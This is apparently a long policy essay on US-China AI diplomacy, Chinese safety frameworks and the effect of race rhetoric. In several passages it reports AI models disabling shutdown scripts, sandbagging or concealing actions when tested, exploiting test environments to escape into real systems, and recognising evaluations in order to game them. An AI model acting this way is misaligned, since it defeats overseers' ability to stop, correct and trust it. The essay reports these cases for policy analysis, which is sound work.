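In 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended its climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues with America. Similar breakdowns had followed the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese jet in 2001. The loss of the climate talks is a problem for Kimmel's own approach, because China suspended them even though both countries had an interest in them. He suggests that public backing from the two presidents would give officials political cover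 to continue, but officials would lose that cover as soon as either president became angry.

In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the defence line the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Objections and replies

Some American critics doubt that talks are worth having. As Kimmel describes their argument, Beijing has an incentive to concede little, and may want a dialogue mainly to look responsible or to delay binding rules. It might also mean something different by the same words. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Kimmel grants much of this. He would leave export controls to the existing economic talks and accept that the two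 sides will never agree on censorship, but they could still discuss dangers that threaten both countries.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a similarly narrow agenda, limited to a modest exchange of technical practice with nothing to negotiate. It would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise rejects any deal in which America eases its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. A narrow agenda avoids the hardest arguments, but it also gives Beijing less reason to take part, because it leaves out export controls, the subject Chinese diplomats most wanted to discuss in 2024.

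Disputes left off the agenda can still do harm. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that tit-for-tat restrictions could undermine the dialogue. It describes American limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots, and a Chinese government database's report of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Some American arguments for talking could add to the suspicion and give Chinese officials who read them good reason to say less. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue lets America see China's weaknesses and learn how to exploit them.

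People who want agreed limits object that crisis talks don't address the pace of development. For this reason, the Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to cover pacing. A hotline lets Washington tell Beijing that an OpenAI agent has escaped, but it doesn't give OpenAI more time to prevent the next escape. If most of the danger comes from haste, developers would be making larger accidents more likely even as the two governments got better at reporting them.

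Kimmel answers that treaties are unlikely in the near term, and that sharing information can build a foundation for more ambitious arrangements. Dylan Welch argues similarly in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He has low expectations but wants the two countries to start building channels before they badly need them. By September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot had all acted outside the limits of their tests, so both governments had accidents to discuss.

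That answer is reasonable if AI develops slowly enough for trust to grow between agreements. It also assumes that both governments want to go further, but Trump has ruled out anything that would "control" the technology. He can support the same hotline as the former negotiators, who see it as a first step, but he may not agree to anything beyond it.

The balloon incident suggests that a crisis line may go unused when it is needed. A defender of the AI channel could reply that China had sent the balloon and had little to gain from an angry call, whereas neither government wants an escaped AI agent in its power grid. But in the first hours it may be unclear whether an attack was deliberate, and a government that suspects one of its own developers may stay silent until it is sure.

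A crisis channel also needs people on both ends who understand the problem and have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that can evaluate models and also has authority over national security. Because much of the expertise is in the companies, Kimmel wants governments to consult developers and outside scientists before they settle the agenda, and to ask which industry practices both countries could endorse. He would begin with a working group to exchange information about incidents that neither side would lose much by sharing, along with the lessons each side drew. Regular exchanges would also give officials practice in using the channel before they had to report something serious.

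## How Chinese officials, researchers and companies see the matter

Chinese diplomats, security officials, technical experts and company founders rarely contradict the Communist Party in public, but they stress different dangers and want different things from AI. An American proposal that appeals to a safety researcher in Beijing may alarm the Ministry of State Security. Yet Americans discussing coordination often treat China as a single actor with a single aim.

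### What the government asks for

Xi Jinping set out the official position on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he began with development and called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source work and put AI to use. He turned next to risk, and wanted AI to stay under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Under the same heading, he urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security or to place one country's security above that of others.

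That last demand is mostly about American chip controls. Chinese officials say that every country has a right to develop AI and that no country may hold the others back. The state news agency Xinhua argued in a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), that artificial technical barriers only widen the gap between countries and add to the risks.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains the objection in more practical terms, by describing the conditions on which Washington let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and backdoors. The Fudan scholars thought Beijing was unlikely to build critical infrastructure on supplies it considered insecure. The narrow American agendas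 leave out chips, which the scholars called the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks about AI.

China looks to the United Nations for global AI rules. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in September 2026 that no country or company could find solutions alone and that the UN should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xi has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he promoted at a summit of Pacific economies in autumn 2025, as China Focus notes. In Shanghai he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

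A body in which developing countries have a say would probably suit Beijing better than a group of leading developers. But only a few countries can train frontier models, so limits on training would depend far more on Washington and Beijing than on a vote of nearly 200 governments. China has accepted a bilateral incident channel, so it does not insist on going through the UN for everything.

### Framework 3.0

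China's most detailed official account of frontier risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

In earlier editions, TC260 treated loss of control as something that might happen one day. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Carnegie Endowment read the 2025 edition as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understood AI risks. In the 2026 edition, TC260 says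 several of the dangers have already begun.

TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself, as models optimise their own learning and each version helps to produce a better one. It says that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", in the translation in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

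TC260 deals with deception and escape together, under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. A model pursuing a goal may take system privileges without permission, get round safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
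- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last example closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. If that was the source, TC260 used an American accident as an example in a Chinese policy document within about two months.

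The framework also shows where Chinese and American ideas of AI safety differ. TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority. It lists export controls as a safety risk because "individual countries" use them to cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese officials who agree to discuss AI safety may therefore expect to discuss American trade policy, while their American counterparts expect to discuss AI agents escaping human control.

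### Guidance and binding rules

Framework 3.0 is guidance, so it creates no legal duties for developers. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that under the framework, developers should validate safety during training, but no independent evaluator has an enforceable right to keep monitoring it.

The binding duties are mainly in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, the 2023 rules that Abiri discusses. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to pass a security assessment and file its service with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must police content, protect users and label what the AI produces. Because the company serves the public, regulators can also inspect its training data, how that data was annotated, and its algorithms.

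This leaves gaps for frontier models. Zhao points out that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service, and the developer can't recall the copies once people have downloaded them. A system that a developer uses only in its own laboratory has no public users. This gap matters for self-improvement because an AI that helps build its successor would do most of that work before the successor's launch.

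Chinese officials are writing rules for AI agents. In May 2026 three agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

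Amodei has proposed going further than any of these rules by having independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with continuing access to models in training. China has not proposed this, and American law doesn't require it. Chinese regulators have more formal power over public chatbots than American federal regulators do, but neither country has a settled way to supervise a dangerous model before its release.

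### Chen Yixin and the language of rivalry

The day before the framework came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article about AI in the internet regulator's magazine. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He quotes Xi on "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition" and wants China to mobilise national resources and rely on itself.

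JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his list of six risks:

1. "Hostile forces" could use fake videos and automated accounts to undermine the Party's rule.
2. AI makes hacking cheaper and easier. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies can collect more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by using foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use blacklists, export controls and closed models to hold others back.
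5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions disrupt social governance faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

The list omits AI that escapes human control, although TC260 gave that risk a prominent place a day later. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not a shared mission. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that he saw the article as a message to both foreigners and Chinese companies that political security would never give way to an international safety agreement.

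Gao's reading is reasonable for the Ministry of State Security, whose job is to look for foreign threats, but less reasonable for the government as a whole. Chen himself called for more international cooperation, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. The same month, China's deputy ambassador to the UN urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race.

Chen's article is evidence that Americans are not the only ones who describe AI as a struggle between great powers. Milder versions of this description appear in Chinese state media. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team" and boasts that the country has kept the initiative in AI in its own hands. Still, Chen's stated aims are initiative and self-reliance, not the dominance that Trump's action plan calls for. The rivalry Chen describes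 is over chips, hacking tools, technical standards and weapons. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction between ordinary competition, which both countries admit to, and a race to superintelligence.

Most of Chen's complaints about America concern its actions, such as restricting chips and building models that can hack, rather than its rhetoric. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, puts more blame on American attitudes. In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* (2026), Li accuses Washington of zero-sum thinking left over from the Cold War and asks both countries to compete with restraint. But Li's examples are also mostly policies, including export controls and investment bans. Friendlier rhetoric alone would probably not satisfy either Chen or Li.

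Li also argues against trying to lock in a lead. AI's technical path is still unsettled, and large language models may not be its final stage, so no country can predict or control where the technology goes. If Li is right, America could spend years defending an advantage in the wrong kind of AI. Anthropic would presumably answer that any new approach will also need a lot of compute.

### Researchers close to the state

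Chinese academics who work on AI safety agree with their Western colleagues more than Chen does. For example, two prominent scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, joined Western researchers in a statement in London in April 2026. It warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities of a state, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tse, quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

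Outsiders can't easily judge how much these scientists influence policy. Their main organisation, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, includes two agencies with direct government ties. According to China Focus, this gives researchers a route to officials but makes it hard for foreigners to tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or an official one.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival and that in an "intelligence explosion" it might develop goals at odds with what people expect. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view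 rather than a change of policy.

Americans who want an agreement have been collecting statements of this kind. MIRI, a California research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, compiled them in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including Xi's promise in Shanghai to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotations show that Chinese leaders take the subject seriously, but the memo covers only promising signals, and Chen's article two months later was not encouraging.

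### Superintelligence or wide use

China's State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in 2025 to spread AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Global Times reports that over 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI and that more than 600 million people in China use generative AI.

The leading companies want more than this. DeepSeek hopes to become a "driving force" in developing AGI and to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. In September 2026, Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". That round was more than twice the total that the publication Transformer had cited in the spring as a sign that Chinese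 developers were not racing to AGI.

Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has described recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). In a separate paper, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions set out a five-stage path to self-improving AI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). In the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose its own improvements, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining its methods of improvement.

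The researchers gave no timetable, and they called for verified test environments so that no system would adopt an update before someone had shown it to be safe. But they argued that automating AI research could give a developer a competitive advantage, which is a reason to skip the safety check when a rival is close.

It isn't clear that these companies want superintelligence. One blogger, jacquesthibs, has the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AI that matches people but think much less about AI far beyond them. That distinction may not last if they succeed, because an AI that keeps improving its own methods has no obvious reason to stop at the human level. But Z.ai's plans weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that only one country is trying, at least where companies are concerned.

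Chinese executives talk openly about how little compute they have. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production as a main bottleneck, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao also says that China has too few people willing to take very risky bets. He thinks Chinese teams can quickly reproduce a method once somebody has shown that it works, and often do it more efficiently.

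These remarks help supporters of export controls, because the people the controls target confirm that chips are scarce. They also fit Kwan Yee Ng's point that Chinese laboratories' priorities partly reflect their present resources. Yao's second point is awkward for both sides of the American debate. If Chinese developers are best at following, they may stay close behind the United States, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too, and an American acceleration would not leave them far behind.

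Investors also affect how fast Chinese developers move. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, are publicly listed. Zhao points out that a company whose funding depends on showing growth has reason to release products sooner, while one that can't afford enough compute may have to postpone training. Some of the competitive pressure in China would therefore remain even if relations with America improved.

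### What the developers do about safety

Chinese developers disclose more about safety than they used to, but still not much. Anthropic counted three of thirteen leading developers publishing safety results as of 2025, and Jewish World Review counted five of ten by September 2026, but the two counts cover different groups of companies, so we can't calculate a precise rate of improvement from them. The American government's jailbreaking tests of a DeepSeek model are a poor guide to the models that DeepSeek and its rivals sell now.

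An alliance of Chinese AI companies issued voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The following July, a state research institute, working with Tsinghua and others, released an expanded version that added international cooperation and precautions against frontier risks, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The institute said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. A year later, half of the leading developers still published no results, so the commitments had not yet made disclosure normal.

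Moonshot has gone further than disclosure by removing cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The previous model, Kimi K3, got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. For an open-weight model, removing such material is a better precaution than teaching the model to refuse, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. A determined hacker could still teach the model the missing material, but that takes more skill and effort.

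TC260 accepts in its framework that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. Chinese developers argue that open weights help defenders, and Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents supports this argument. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work. A model that knows less about attacks may also be less useful to the people investigating them, which would be a drawback of Moonshot's precaution.

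Even good test results are becoming harder to trust. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every evaluation a developer publishes. If America and China agreed to test their models before release, they would first need tests that the models could not recognise.

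## Whether rhetoric raises competitive pressure

Testing whether race rhetoric raises competitive pressure would require changing the rhetoric while keeping the rivalry the same. America and China would have the same chips, models, armed forces and export controls, but their politicians and executives would describe AI as a risky industry in which two countries compete, rather than as a race that one of them must win. If developers then tested their models for longer, or governments passed safety rules they would otherwise have rejected, the rhetoric must have been adding to the pressure. If nothing changed, the pressure was coming from other sources.

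The main views differ on whether rhetoric raises competitive pressure. On Amodei's reasoning, developers respond to how close their rivals are, so a strong Chinese model should make them hurry but a speech should not. Critics of the race story expect talk of China to weaken support for safety rules and defeat bills that would otherwise pass. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University agrees with them that the framing is "not merely rhetorical", because it changes how policymakers and companies in both countries see the relationship. Supporters of agreed limits often compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which each side gains most from cooperating but only if the other cooperates too. In their view, rhetoric matters if it makes each side expect the other to race, and should matter less once inspectors can check compliance. People who want the two countries to compete while limiting their talks to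 crises expect narrow agreements to survive the rhetoric. Chen Yixin's complaints about chip controls suggest that gentler speeches would change little in Beijing.

### Experiments with messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test on Americans and published it in 2019. Their survey had 2,000 participants from the polling firm YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that then housed their research group. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the wording. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else, and the other participants read one of three short news articles:

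- A senior National Security Council official said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI that benefits all people, in an article with the same warning about war.

Participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

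Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The nationalist article changed neither answer, perhaps because readers already believed most of it. Elsewhere in the survey, 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about America. Hawking's article had no clear effect either, although its warning was much like Musk's. With three articles and two questions, one clear result out of six may be partly due to chance.

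A more basic limitation is that the control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment compares different messages about a race and can't show what happens when nobody mentions one. Participants' answers about competing and cooperating were almost uncorrelated, so many of them saw no conflict between the two.

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have mostly presented falling behind China as a possible result of regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), from the polling firm Change Research, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result, though most of them also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Other polls also show that Americans care about leading. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership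 in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Only 22% of the 3,488 adults whom the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June called it not too or not at all important.

The China argument does seem to move some people. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership could soften support for limits, but that rapid development remained a minority position. Other changes in wording have a similar effect. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight using eight wordings, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute favours regulation and used an opt-in web panel,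 so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a majority supported oversight under every wording.

Talk of winning is not especially popular by itself. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. Respondents read a statement by David Sacks, without his name, that America must do everything it can "to help our companies win" and remove red tape. About 35% agreed and 21% disagreed, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment.

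Worry about China can increase support for coordination. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A politician who says "China won't stop" may therefore persuade some listeners to oppose a domestic law and others to want a treaty.

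In the largest recent experiment, which did not mention a race, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. In China the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. People in five of the countries preferred international to national rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the American and Chinese responses to the two countries' competitive positions in AI. Rivalry may well have made people in both countries less interested in international rules, but people in any powerful country might prefer that it set its own rules.

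### What opinion surveys leave out

A few executives at each frontier developer, not the people surveyed, decide when to release a model. They know far more about their rivals than voters do and have much more money at stake. Voters also give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety matters more than beating China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, so executives may not share the public's priorities.

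An experiment on state legislators comes closer to the people who make decisions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Each version stressed either technological competition or ethics. According to *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the competition story concerned America and China, and the ethical one was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

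Emails with stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the basic emails, and emails with expert information increased it by 28%. Engagement meant clicking on links, or registering for or attending a webinar. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics with legislators of either party. This is evidence against the idea that mentioning China is especially effective at getting politicians' attention. But the experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and clicking on a link about China doesn't show how a legislator will vote.

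### Behaviour in a race

Another kind of experiment measures what people do when they compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step by choosing Safe or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also paid more right away, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

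Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 90% as with 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers looked for other patterns only afterwards, which makes those findings more tentative. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if an opponent had just chosen it.

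The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. All the players read the same description of the game, so the experiment can show the effect of a rival's conduct but not of the word "race".

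Psychologists and economists have tested whether a game's name alone changes how people play, using games unrelated to AI. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in 2004, about two thirds of players cooperated when the researchers called it the "Community Game", but only about a third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it vanished when the players moved one after the other. They concluded that the name had changed what players expected of each other more than what they wanted. If competition over AI works the same way, race rhetoric does most harm when neither country can see what the other is doing, and inspections would weaken its effect.

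### The China argument in American politics

The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But the argument has often failed. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft instead, in 2019.

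SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses, and he did not mention China. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans. China was no less of a rival by then, so the contents of the two bills probably mattered more than the argument about China. That argument may have influenced Newsom privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

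Supporters of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws also used this argument, but it is hard to credit the argument with much effect. The House approved the ban as part of a huge budget bill, which many members supported for other reasons, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After Republican leaders failed again with another bill, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to propose a national framework to Congress. An executive order can pressure states but can't cancel their laws by itself.

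Politicians had good reasons to be wary of the ban. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would stop states from regulating AI. In an experiment, Toscano and Stone told people that a candidate, randomly a Democrat or a Republican, held a particular position on AI. In each of the six states they studied closely, candidates who supported limiting state AI laws lost more voters than they gained. Republicans nationally were about neutral on that position, but those in Michigan and Louisiana reacted strongly against it.

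Developers used the argument again in March 2025, when they advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. Lehane's letter for OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. But Trump had already made American dominance the goal in a January order. Google's submission, quoted by Abiri, used the order's wording when it welcomed the aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The companies were at least partly repeating the government's own rhetoric.

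The companies didn't get everything they wanted. The plan promised faster permits for data centres, which the administration already favoured, but it didn't address copyright or include the federal override of state laws that Google wanted. Anthropic, which also appealed to American dominance, asked the government both to remove obstacles to deploying AI and to develop the ability to test powerful models, and the plan included some of each. Appeals to American dominance can support both deregulation and safety testing, so they probably didn't determine which one the White House chose.

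In one clear case, David Sacks cited Chinese competition to defend a decision Trump had already made. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 proved that Trump had been right. The release may have made the decision easier to defend, but Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order.

Companies and investors have also made this argument to the public. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told him in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund called Leading the Future. It has raised over $100 million to support candidates who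 favour AI and to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority.

The polls from 2026 suggest that these campaigns have not persuaded most voters to stop supporting regulation. The advertisements may instead work by making politicians afraid that a well-funded group will oppose them. If so, what the advertisements say matters less than the money behind them, since the same fund could attack a supporter of regulation over taxes or crime.

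The strongest evidence that rhetoric changes policy is the chip controls of October 2022. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people who had worked for the commission or on related research then joined the Biden administration and helped design the controls. Officials kept stressing China even when not speaking for the record, according to Axios journalists quoted in Transformer, so they evidently believed what they said. But someone who believes a rival is dangerous may restrict its chips without calling the competition a race.

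Race rhetoric can also make cooperation embarrassing. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but America set the global standard. Within about a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. The hostile language may have limited what the two governments could discuss, but it did not stop them from considering talks.

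### Rivals at home and abroad

The release of DeepSeek's R1 is a natural test of how American developers respond to a Chinese competitor. Within days, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's app store. Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, but Altman had said two weeks earlier that it would come out around then. DeepSeek may have had more influence on what OpenAI released than on when. Altman soon admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in March he announced plans to release one.

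OpenAI later postponed that open-weight model to run more safety tests. Altman announced the delay on July 11, 2025, the day Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight competitor. Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted time to improve its model, but either way, the Chinese release was followed by a delay rather than a rushed launch.

American AI developers have shown more obvious alarm about each other than about Chinese competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard the following February. In 2024, according to press reports, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and safety staff had little more than a week to test it. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive,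 Sam Altman, also declared a code red and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks.

These examples support Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is mostly among American companies, but they don't prove it. Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers, while many American businesses won't use a Chinese chatbot. DeepSeek was still somewhat behind the best American models in January 2025. A Chinese model that overtook them all might cause as much alarm as Gemini 3 did. Journalists are also more likely to hear about code reds than about ordinary scheduling decisions.

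OpenAI's written rules do not distinguish between domestic rivals such as xAI and foreign ones such as DeepSeek. In April 2025, the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

It seems, then, that American developers hurry mainly because they compete with one another, but cite China when they ask the government for something. If so, race rhetoric affects them mainly by helping to defeat laws, and it is encouraging that the ban on state AI laws failed.

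### The missile gap and the atomic bomb

The American "missile gap" is a well-documented case of one country exaggerating another's lead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes and doubted the gap existed, so he resisted the largest increases in spending. But he couldn't reveal his evidence, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960.

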